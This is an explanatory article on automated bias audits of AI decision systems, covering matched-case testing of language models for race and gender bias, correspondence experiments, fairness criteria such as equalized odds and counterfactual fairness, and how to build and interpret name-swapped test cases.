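# Automated bias audits of AI decision systems: testing for unequal treatment with generated cases

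## What an automated bias audit does

An automated bias audit tests whether an AI decision system treats people differently because of a trait such as race, sex or age. The auditor takes a case, such as a job application, makes copies that differ only in some sign of the trait, sends them to the system and compares the answers. Software writes and sends most of the cases, so a single audit can contain many thousands. Hiring is the most familiar setting, but researchers also apply the test to lending and medicine.

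In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), for example, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues submitted two versions of a human resources administrator's résumé to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, with instructions to act as a recruiter. One version was for Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the other was for Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Their work history, education and skills were identical. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders in six racial or ethnic groups, and asked the model for a salary estimate for each version. GPT-4o-mini's estimates averaged $899 higher for the male versions, though on a single résumé the female version could get the higher estimate.

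The target system is the AI decision system under audit, here GPT-4o-mini. Auditors often have only black-box access to it, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model, its code or its training data. The protected attributes here are gender and race, traits on which a decision should not depend, by law or by the auditor's own standard. Because the applicants are fictional and have no actual gender or race, the auditor instead changes the demographic cue, the part of the case that signals group membership. Copies of a case that are identical except for this cue form a matched set.

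A cue can be a name alone. Keita and colleagues instead combined a name and honorific, pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and wording that people more often apply to men or to women. This combination is closer to a real résumé, but its effect is harder to interpret because "technical lead" and "people manager" differ in more than the gender they suggest. When the researchers gave both versions the same wording, the name, honorific and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect.

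Which decision the audit covers also matters. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that recruitment software now ranges from programs that score one person against one job, through ranked lists of candidates, to agents that search over many steps. Good evidence about one component does not establish how the whole process behaves. Even a single model can show different amounts of bias in different kinds of output. Keita and colleagues found only a small tilt towards managerial titles for men in the lists of suggested jobs they collected, but the salary estimates favoured men in all five models they tested.

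### From fictitious applicants to generated cases

The method predates automated audits. To find out whether employers discriminate, economists used to compare Black and white workers with similar skills in survey data. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) explains that an employer sees far more of an applicant than a researcher does, so any gap between the groups might come from something the employer saw and the survey left out. Other researchers sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews, but two actors differ in many small ways, and they know what the study is for.

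Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. The jobs were in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. Each employer typically received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, the researchers randomly assigned a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, to one résumé and a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, to the other. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then surveyed people in public places in Chicago and dropped names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that many did not associate with the expected race.

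Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for résumés with Black-sounding names. Eight more years of experience raised the callback rate by about as much as this gap of 3.2 percentage points. Names were assigned to résumés at random, so differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap. This design is called a correspondence experiment, and almost everything in an automated bias audit comes from it.

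Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, enlarged the design to compare individual companies. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large firms, sampling up to 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county. Most jobs received eight applications, in pairs with one Black and one white name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for the applicants' other characteristics. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers could identify 23 firms as discriminating while limiting the expected share of false accusations among them to 5%.

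Both experiments end when an employer first contacts an applicant, so they would not detect bias in interviews. They would also miss bias that affects only applicants with qualifications outside the range on the fictitious résumés. A name is an imperfect stand-in for race, and some employers may not notice the name.

Audits of language models openly copy the design. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of medical advice, traces name-based testing back to the labour economists. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) present each profile of a job applicant, borrower or patient under names that signal different races and genders.

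### What changes when the decision-maker is software

Automated audits are faster and take less work than résumé studies of human employers. Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, describes how the résumé study's team faxed applications, set up phone numbers with voicemail and waited months for data to analyse. Mullainathan's later study of a health-care algorithm in effect put the same question to a program hundreds of thousands of times. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted Kline and colleagues' design to language models and tested each of fourteen models on 24,024 matched pairs of applicants.

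Low cost matters more because the audited systems keep changing. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, argue that hand-built audits cannot keep up with how often companies retrain their matching software. In their pipeline, language models write neutral résumés and then add one demographic signal at a time. A program then ranks the candidates and produces a report.

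Exact repetition is probably the more important change. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer four different résumés, so randomisation gave them a reliable average but couldn't show how one employer would have treated the same résumé under the other name. An auditor of software can send the identical case under both names and compare the answers. The auditor also needs to send the identical case twice under the same name, because language models sometimes answer the same request differently. The expected difference between repeated answers to identical inputs is the noise floor, and differences between names mean little unless they exceed it.

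Finally, the auditor can adapt the test to early results. Someone who notices a salary gap on nursing résumés can generate five hundred more the same afternoon, or use an auditor agent, a language model that proposes and adapts test cases. By contrast, Kline and colleagues had to wait a day or two between pairs of applications so that employers would not become suspicious.

Automated audits can be less realistic than the field experiments, which observed real employers filling real jobs. Gao and colleagues asked general-purpose models for a one-word yes or no, using their own prompt. An employer's screening product may use the same model with other instructions and filters, so the results may not carry over.

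### Finding unequal treatment and estimating it

Generated cases can serve two aims that people often confuse. The first is to find unequal treatment by producing a discriminatory instance, which is a single input whose decision changes when only the protected attribute changes. This is a form of red teaming, a deliberate search for failures. The second is to estimate how large or how common the unequal treatment is over a defined range of cases. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) use "auditing" only for estimation and describe red teaming as showing that failures exist, but not how common they are. In everyday usage, "bias audit" covers both.

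The flip rate (the share of matched pairs in which changing the cue changes the decision) can be much larger than the net gap between groups. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model Gao and colleagues tested, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, a flip rate of 5.8%. It favoured the white name in 953 of those pairs and the Black name in 443, so the net gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

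GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had a gap of 0.14 points in favour of Black names, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That is a net difference of about 34 pairs. But every model in the study released since 2024 advanced only one of the two applicants in at least 547 pairs, so GPT-5.4-mini must have advanced only the white applicant in more than 250 pairs and only the Black applicant in more than 250 others. A red team looking for bias against either group could therefore collect more than 250 genuine examples, and it would not be apparent from those examples that the differences nearly cancel out overall. Some of the differences may not be about race, since swapping one white name for another might also change the decision in a borderline case.

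Searching harder does not fix this, because a good search targets cases where failures are likely. If it turns up 40 flips in 100 tries, the 40% reflects the search at least as much as the system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a failure rate never depends on the model alone, since changing how failures are elicited or scored changes the rate even if the model stays the same. In Kaur's illustrative example, a search succeeds 90% of the time against both a badly biased system and an acceptable one. The outcome gives the auditor no evidence about which system is being tested, because the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1. If the search succeeds only 10% of the time against the acceptable system, a single run shifts the odds by a factor of nine, toward "badly biased" if it succeeds and toward "acceptable" if it fails.

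A search that finds no bias is also weak evidence that none exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that when a red team finds no risks, it does not follow that the risks are low, particularly if the team had little access or few resources.

An audit that looks only at the average gap between groups can miss unequal treatment. Kline and colleagues found no significant average gap in contact rates between men and women, but the gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

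An audit's aim should depend on the question it is meant to answer. One confirmed discriminatory instance is enough to show that a system *can* treat people unequally, and it gives the developer a specific case to investigate. Comparing two products, or working out how many applicants miss out on an interview because of unequal treatment, requires an estimate of how often such treatment occurs.

### Real records, and who does the audit

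Some bias audits analyse records of decisions about real people instead of using generated cases. The news organisation ProPublica did this with a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Generated cases could not have shown this, because a fictitious defendant has no later record to check the prediction against.

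The health-care algorithm that Mullainathan describes is an even clearer example. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients because its developers had measured sickness by health-care spending, and society spends less on Black patients. A matched set could easily have missed this, because two copies of one patient's record that differed only in race would contain the same spending and might well get the same score.

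In records of real applicants, the groups differ in ways the analyst may not see, which is why Bertrand and Mullainathan ran an experiment instead. This is less of a problem with software if the auditor has every input the program had, but auditors who work without the owner's help often do not. Generated cases isolate the effect of the cue, but their mix of applicants is artificial, so an effect of two points on invented résumés may be larger or smaller among real applicants.

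How much an auditor can see depends largely on their relationship to the company. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) distinguishes first-party audits by a company's own staff, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by outsiders with no contract. Company staff can usually see the most but publish the least. Unusually, the public learned in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Contractors fall in between, and their independence can be disputed. Critics objected when pymetrics, a candidate-screening company, marketed outside researchers' examination of its code as a third-party audit, because pymetrics had funded the study and its employees were among the co-authors.

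Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) advises outsiders to treat their work as a way of identifying instances of bias and not to present it as a conclusive assessment of a whole system. The caution about whole systems is sensible, but outsiders can do more than identify instances of bias when they ask a narrower question. Kline and colleagues estimated a gap for each of 108 firms without cooperation from any of them.

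An audit on generated cases, whoever runs it, goes roughly like this:

1. Choose the decision to test, the groups to compare and the fairness criterion.
2. Build matched sets and check that only the demographic cue differs within each.
3. Send the cases to the target system, some of them repeatedly, and keep every answer.
4. If the aim is to find failures, use the answers to choose further cases.
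5. Compare the differences between groups with the noise floor.
6. If the aim is to estimate, calculate the size of the disparity and its uncertainty on cases that the search did not select.
7. Check the audit itself, for instance by planting a bias of known size and seeing whether the test detects it.
8. Report the result together with the system version, the prompts and the range of cases it covers.

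## Choosing a fairness criterion that the test can check

A fairness criterion specifies which differences in a system's decisions count as unfair. Researchers have proposed many criteria, and a system can satisfy some while violating others. The auditor needs one they can check with the available data, and several well-known criteria can't be checked with generated cases, however many there are.

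In the formulas below, A is a person's group and Ŷ is the system's decision, where Ŷ = 1 is the favourable decision. Y is the true outcome that the system tries to predict, such as whether a borrower repays, and X is everything else in the case. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability that someone in group a receives a favourable decision.

### Comparing groups

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

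P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The impact ratio makes the same comparison by dividing a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and US employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign (the "four-fifths rule"). To calculate either measure, the auditor needs the decisions and group memberships for real applicants.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by approving creditworthy applicants from one group and the same percentage of applicants from the other group at random. Something close to this can happen by accident when the lender has little data on the second group. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, parity rules out even a perfect predictor of repayment.

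Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same chance of a loan among people who would repay and, separately, among people who would default. Equal opportunity is weaker, requiring this only among people who would repay (Y = 1). A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria.

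To check these criteria, an auditor needs to know the decision, the group and the true outcome for each person, but not how the model works. True outcomes are often hard to get, since a lender doesn't learn whether the people it turned down would have repaid, and an employer never sees the work of someone it didn't hire. Hardt and colleagues also prove that two situations with different causes, which people might judge very differently, can produce identical statistics, so no criterion of this kind can distinguish them.

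A further difficulty is that reasonable group criteria conflict. The best-known case is COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica criticised for wrongly flagging Black defendants more often. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity, meaning that defendants it labelled high-risk went on to reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that both sides could be right, because four quantities are tied together in each group:

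FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly labels high-risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it wrongly labels low-risk. If groups have the same PPV but different p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR unless the score predicts perfectly.

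In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose a score had a PPV of 60% and missed 35% of reoffenders in both groups. By the formula, it would wrongly flag 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 28% of the white defendants who did not. Changing the cutoff can shift the imbalance from one kind of error to the other but can't remove it while predictive parity holds.

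Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, 70% have the predicted outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
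- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome also receive the same average score in each group.

All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups (equal base rates). Even approximate versions of all three can hold together only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgment. It doesn't show that fairness is impossible, but an auditor who reports a violation of one condition should say whether the system could have met it without violating another.

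### Comparing individuals

Group criteria can miss unfairness to particular people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose instead that a system should treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

M(x) is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to the possible decisions for person x. The distance d measures how different two people are for the task, and D measures how different their probabilities are. With the simplest choice of D, the chances of an interview for two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points.

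A suitable distance measure d is hard to find. Dwork and colleagues call justifying its availability one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the problem with job applicants. One has a bachelor's degree and another a master's, each with a year of experience, and it is hard to put a number on the distance between them. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that even with an agreed d, no sample of cases can guarantee that the condition holds for every pair in a large population.

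Software testers sidestep the choice of d by comparing only inputs that are identical apart from the protected attribute. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, define a causal discrimination score, which is the share of inputs for which changing the attribute changes the decision. If S(a, x) is the decision for group a and other features x, an input counts when some other group a′ exists for which

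S(a, x) ≠ S(a′, x)

An input is a discriminatory instance if changing only the attribute being tested changes the system's answer. With two groups, the score is the flip rate, meaning the share of all possible inputs that are discriminatory instances. The program Themis estimates this score by drawing random inputs from a description of the valid fields and trying the other values of the attribute on each, stopping when the estimate is precise enough. A big practical advantage over equal opportunity is that nobody has to know the correct decision for any case, since a change in the answer is itself the finding.

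The score can detect differences in treatment that don't appear in selection rates. In one of Galhotra and colleagues' examples, a bank lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The selection rates are equal, so the bank satisfies demographic parity, but purple applicants with large savings are often refused loans they would have received if they were green.

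A decision that changes when only a protected attribute changes is not always unfair. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) illustrates a discriminatory instance with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The prediction changes from no to yes when only the person's age changes, from 23 to 33. This might be a serious problem if a lender uses the model, but it might simply be accurate if a statistician uses it to estimate incomes. Galhotra and colleagues state that discrimination, as they define it, is not necessarily bad.

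### Why a name swap is not a full counterfactual

A person's group can also affect the rest of the application, including their schooling, their income and the jobs they got before. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, build this into their criterion. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changed accordingly:

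P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here y is any possible decision, and Ŷ(A←a′) is the decision the same person would have received as a member of group a′. To compute it, the analyst first uses what is known about the person to infer their unobserved background traits, U. The analyst then sets the group to a′ and recalculates every feature that depends on the group, along with the decision.

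Their example of car insurance shows how this differs from a swap. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In simplified numbers, let a driver's preference for red cars be X = A + U, where A is 1 for that group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. A driver with A = 1 and U = 2 has X = 3.

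Suppose a driver's race is coded as A = 1 and their liking for red cars as X = 3. One insurer ignores race and bases its price on X. If an auditor changes A to 0 and leaves X at 3, the price stays the same and the insurer passes. In Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual, changing the driver's race also lowers X to 2, so the price falls and the insurer fails. A second insurer bases its price on X − A, its estimate of the driver's aggressiveness. It fails the auditor's test because changing only A raises the estimate from 2 to 3, but it passes the counterfactual test because X and A fall together and the estimate stays at 2.

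A name swap misses any disadvantage that reaches the decision through other features, so passing it doesn't establish counterfactual fairness. Failing it doesn't rule out counterfactual fairness either, as the second insurer shows. But in a legal setting, a price that explicitly depends on race may still be a problem, whatever the causal model implies.

The fuller test is hard to apply because it needs a causal model of how group membership affects the other features. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind such models are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that somebody must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. Kusner and colleagues demonstrated their approach on survey data from 21,790 law students. They judged that race and sex affected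 both entrance-exam scores and college grades, so they could not use either directly. Instead, they inferred a hidden trait, "knowledge", from a model they had postulated. Their fair predictors of first-year grades had typical errors of 0.918 and 0.929, compared with 0.894 for a model that only left out race and sex. The loss of accuracy is small, but the predictors' fairness depends on how accurate the postulated model is.

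Papers on auditing often blur this distinction. Yashwant and colleagues write that Kusner and colleagues' definition "maps almost directly" onto matched résumés, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the definition as changing demographic information while holding other attributes constant. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two criteria in *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) also do so in *AgentFairBench*, a test of language models in hiring, lending and medical triage. They describe their name substitution as a change to "a surface proxy for perceived demographics" and claim no stronger guarantee, a description that is accurate for nearly every audit that swaps names.

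### What matched sets can measure

A matched set isolates the effect of the cue, so it works well for testing causal discrimination but poorly for most other criteria.

| Criterion | What the auditor needs | Can matched sets check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, impact ratio | Decisions and groups of real applicants | Only for the generated mix of cases |
| Equal opportunity, equalized odds | The same, plus true outcomes | Only against labels that the auditor assigns |
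| Predictive parity, calibration | Decisions or scores, groups and true outcomes | No |
| Individual fairness | An agreed measure of similarity | Only for copies that the auditor treats as equivalent |
| Causal discrimination | Black-box access | Yes, for the cue and cases tested |
| Counterfactual fairness | A causal model of what group membership affects | Only if the model also supplies the changed features |

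The flip rate and the impact ratio can diverge widely. For example, a hypothetical screening program ignores names and rejects every résumé with an employment gap. Among real applicants, 50% of group A and 30% of group B have no gap and pass, so the impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, well below four-fifths. But both copies in a matched pair have the same employment history and always receive the same decision, so the flip rate is 0 no matter how many pairs are tested.

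Other criteria would need facts that the matched pairs don't contain. Suppose half of the applicants in each group would do the job well, and everyone who passes is among them. Then the program accepts all the good candidates in group A but only 60% of those in group B, which violates equal opportunity. If instead only 30% of group B would do the job well, and those are the people who pass, the program satisfies equal opportunity. Whether it satisfies counterfactual fairness depends on why group B has more gaps. It doesn't if, for example, earlier employers laid off members of group B first because of their group.

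Galhotra and colleagues cite a similar real case, the software that Amazon used in 2016 to decide which parts of the United States would get free same-day delivery. The software did not explicitly consider race, but it excluded minority neighbourhoods, often when all the surrounding neighbourhoods got the service. A test that changed only a customer's name would not have revealed this exclusion.

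The second program does respond to names. In 4% of matched pairs, it accepts the group A copy and rejects the group B copy, and it never does the reverse. It accepts 50% of the group A copies and 46% of the group B copies, so the impact ratio is 0.46/0.50 = 0.92. This is well above 0.8, even though the program rejects 8% of the group B copies whose group A counterparts it accepts. With group A's selection rate still at 50%, that share could rise to 20% before the ratio fell below 0.8.

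The ratio also depends on how selective the program is. If it accepted 10% of the group A copies and 6% of the group B copies, the same 4% flip rate would produce a ratio of 0.60. An auditor who generates strong applicants will therefore tend to get a more reassuring ratio than one who generates weak applicants, even if group B loses the same number of places because of the name. I would report the flip rate and both selection rates alongside any impact ratio from generated cases.

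Galhotra and colleagues prove that when every group has the same cases, as in a matched set, the gap between selection rates cannot exceed the causal discrimination score. The two are equal for the second program because every flip favors the same group. The bound does not hold for real applicants. The first program, for example, has a gap of 20 points and a flip rate of 0.

Auditors can still use the error-rate formulas. Yashwant and colleagues generate both suitable and unsuitable candidates for each job, then compute equal opportunity and equalized odds on the results. This helps check whether a cue hurts strong candidates' chances of selection or improves weak ones', and a test with only strong candidates would miss the second effect. But "suitable" here means only that the generator wrote the candidate to fit the job. Groups built from matched copies also have equal base rates by construction,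 so the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues identified cannot appear in the test even if it is severe among the system's real users.

### Can an auditor change only race or sex?

Matched tests have a reputation as the gold standard for detecting discrimination, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that the causal idea behind them also appears in algorithmic fairness criteria and US law. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this idea misunderstands race. Most scholars in the field say they believe that slavery, segregation, immigration law and other institutions, rather than biology, created racial categories, and that these institutions still affect what people can achieve and how others interpret it. If so, no two people can be identical except for race, because the same credential can mean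 something different for each of them.

In Kohler-Hausmann's example, a man and a woman with identical résumés apply for a job wearing identical skirts. A skirt means something different on each of them, so the candidates differ in more than their sex. Whether an employer who rejects the man has discriminated depends on what it is fair to expect people to wear at work, which callback rates can't measure.

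Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a related argument against causal models. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to competitive ones. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the causal diagrams that Kusner and colleagues use, separates the direct effect of sex on admission from its indirect effect through choice of department. This separation assumes modularity, meaning that one causal link can be changed without changing the others.

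Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social category, not a separate effect of it. They compare separating the two to asking what effect being Catholic has apart from the Pope, the Mass and the resurrection. If those beliefs and practices make Catholicism what it is, removing them from the category leaves something else, and we learn little about Catholicism by studying its effects, even though some individual Catholics skip Mass.

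Defenders of causal language have given different answers. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, argues that nobody can explain racial discrimination without assuming that race is a cause. Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for many narrower changes, and interpret randomised names as an intervention on one aspect of race, "race perception". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived*, dispute that reply too. They describe it as the predominant view among causal inference researchers, who commonly equate an effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, the legal term for treating someone differently because of a protected trait.

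For an audit of software, I think a narrower reply is enough. The effect of replacing one name with another is well defined, whatever race is. That effect is the software's response to everything the name suggests, including social class, as Morla and colleagues say of their own test. The objection is more serious for counterfactual fairness, which needs a causal model with race or sex as a separate variable.

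It also affects how the auditor should interpret a flip. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that matched tests can provide evidence of discrimination, but says they persuade people because people already share the moral view that applicants with matching credentials deserve the same treatment. An employer who disliked freckles could fail an equally rigorous test, but few people would consider that comparably wrong. A flip shows that the program responds to the signal, and the auditor needs a separate argument for why it shouldn't.

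The auditor also has to judge what to hold fixed. Suppose a woman's résumé has a gap for maternity leave. If the auditor copies the gap onto the man's résumé, the test can detect a program that penalises gaps more heavily for women, but not one that rejects everyone with a gap. If the auditor removes the gap from the man's résumé, the test can detect both programs, but a different decision for the man no longer shows that the program responded to sex itself. Either design can be reasonable, provided the auditor states which one they used and why.

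## Building matched test cases

A matched set starts with a base profile, such as a résumé without a name. The auditor then chooses a demographic cue and the groups to compare, fixes the context (such as the job description and instructions), and checks the finished copies before sending them. A mistake at any of these steps can hide a real disparity or create a false one.

### Base profiles near the decision threshold

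Base profiles can be real or invented. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used real complaints from US consumers about financial companies, while *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) used 20 invented résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. Real documents have the irregular detail that invented ones lack, but they may contain traces of the writer's background.

Some profiles have to lie close to the point where the decision changes, or the audit can miss bias. Suppose a program scores résumés out of 100, shortlists those with at least 70, and deducts 2 points for one group's names. A résumé worth 90 drops to 88 and still passes, and one worth 50 fails under any name. Changing the name flips the decision only for résumés worth at least 70 but less than 72. If the base profiles are spread evenly from 60 to 80, the flip rate is 10%. If they are spread from 80 to 100, it is zero,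 although the program is just as biased.

Chen and Xiao tried to avoid this problem by using résumés that met every mandatory requirement of the job but only 80–90% of the desirable ones. Most of the nine models they tested still shortlisted every candidate, so the shortlisting rates could not reveal a disparity. The acceptance rates in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* were lower, at 56% for shortlisting and loan approval and 36% for urgent medical escalation, which left more room for a disparity to appear. But even a rate near 50% does not guarantee that a test can reveal a disparity, since a system might always accept half of the profiles and always reject the rest.

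A safer approach is to run a pilot, adding or removing experience one year at a time until the decision changes. The auditor should report that the resulting flip rate describes borderline applicants. If the system also returns a score, the auditor should record it, because a 2-point penalty can be detected whether the applicant scores near 90 or near 70. Chen and Xiao's models gave suitability scores, which showed that any common effect of ethnic background was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

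### The Heckman–Siegelman critique

The strength of the base profiles can change which group appears to be treated worse. Heckman and Siegelman raised this problem for audits of human employers in 1993, and Heckman illustrated it with a simple model in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998). In the model, an employer interviews applicants whose perceived productivity exceeds a threshold. Productivity depends partly on what the résumé shows, which is the same for both applicants in a pair, and partly on things it doesn't show.

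Suppose the employer expects the hidden part to have the same average in groups A and B but to vary more in group A. If the résumé is weak, only an unusually good hidden part can lift an applicant over the threshold, and that is more common in A. If the résumé is strong, only an unusually bad hidden part can sink the applicant, which is also more common in A. If the hidden part follows a normal distribution, then

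P(interview) = Φ((x + γ − c)/σ)

Here x is the productivity the résumé shows, c is the threshold, σ is the spread of the hidden part in the applicant's group, and γ is any penalty for belonging to that group. Φ converts the result into a probability. With no penalty, and spreads of 1.5 for A and 1 for B as in Heckman's example, 25% of A applicants and 16% of B applicants get interviews when their résumés are one unit below the threshold. When their résumés are one unit above it, 75% of A and 84% of B do. An audit could therefore find discrimination against either group, depending on the résumés it uses, even though the employer holds both groups to the same standard.

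*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) proposes a correction that requires résumés of varying quality. A better résumé changes the chance of an interview less in the group whose hidden part varies more. Comparing the effect of qualifications in the two groups therefore gives the ratio of the spreads, which lets the analyst estimate γ separately. The correction assumes that a qualification adds the same amount to perceived productivity in both groups.

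In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, better résumés raised callback rates from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Neumark's correction strengthened the evidence of discrimination against Black applicants, though the estimated difference in spreads was not statistically significant. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to ten experiments. The four housing studies' findings held up. In the six labour-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

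The critique is weaker for audits of software. The same program can evaluate one profile under both names, so if its decision reliably changes, it is responding to the name. The cause could be a penalty on the name or a learned assumption about uncertainty.

The dependence on profile strength does carry over. A language model might give credentials less weight under one group's names, which could favour that group among weak applicants and hurt it among strong ones. An auditor can vary the strength of the profiles and report the gap at each level, without relying on Neumark's statistical assumptions. Scores also help, since Neumark notes that the problem is simpler for continuous outcomes, such as price quotes.

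### What each cue conveys

No cue signals group membership and nothing else.

| Cue | Example | What else it may convey |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A first name and surname | Class, age, citizenship, foreignness |
| Pronoun | "She reports chest pain" | Little in running text; on a résumé, perhaps age or politics |
| Explicit statement | "The applicant is a Black man" | That the detail is relevant, or that the case is a test |
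| Dialect or writing style | Vocabulary, grammar, formality | Education, politeness, how clear the facts are |
| Affiliation or interest | Volunteering at a Vietnamese community centre | Initiative, skills, religion |
| Photograph | A headshot | Age, dress, attractiveness |

Names are the usual way to signal race or gender, and the most studied. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 first names. The ratings of these characteristics varied widely even among names associated with the same race and gender. *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which takes its names from this database, points out that people also rate some names as more foreign than others.

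Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, surveyed 4,026 people in the United States on their perceptions of 600 full names. Respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to think someone was a US citizen if the name was Hispanic than if it was white. They also associated Black and Hispanic names with less education and lower incomes. A lending model that treats applicants with Hispanic names worse might therefore be responding to presumed citizenship or income. This may not be a defence for the lender, but it affects what the developer needs to fix.

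Names also suggest age. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most of them did so strongly, and that older-sounding names were much more likely to seem white than Black. Perceived ages poorly matched the average birth years of people with those names, so birth records are an unreliable guide to how old a name sounds. Morla and colleagues left age out of their test because they would have had to state it in the profile, but the names they used may have suggested ages anyway.

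An auditor can limit these problems with a perception check, asking before the audit what each name suggests. Respondents in Crabtree and colleagues' study identified the intended race 85% of the time for names from their own group and 71% for names from other groups. If the cue is missed, the measured effect shrinks. In a software audit, the target system is what must detect the cue, so the auditor should put the same questions to the model in a separate session where possible. Morla and colleagues' perception check recovered the intended race almost perfectly, but perceived class closely followed race.

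Using several names per group reduces the effect of individual names' quirks on the comparison. Suppose these quirks shift a program's scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one name per group, the difference between two groups' average scores has a standard error of 2.8 points from the quirks alone, however many résumés the auditor sends. With five names per group it falls to 1.3 points, and with fifty to 0.4. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* used five names for each of eight combinations of race and gender and put every name on every profile.

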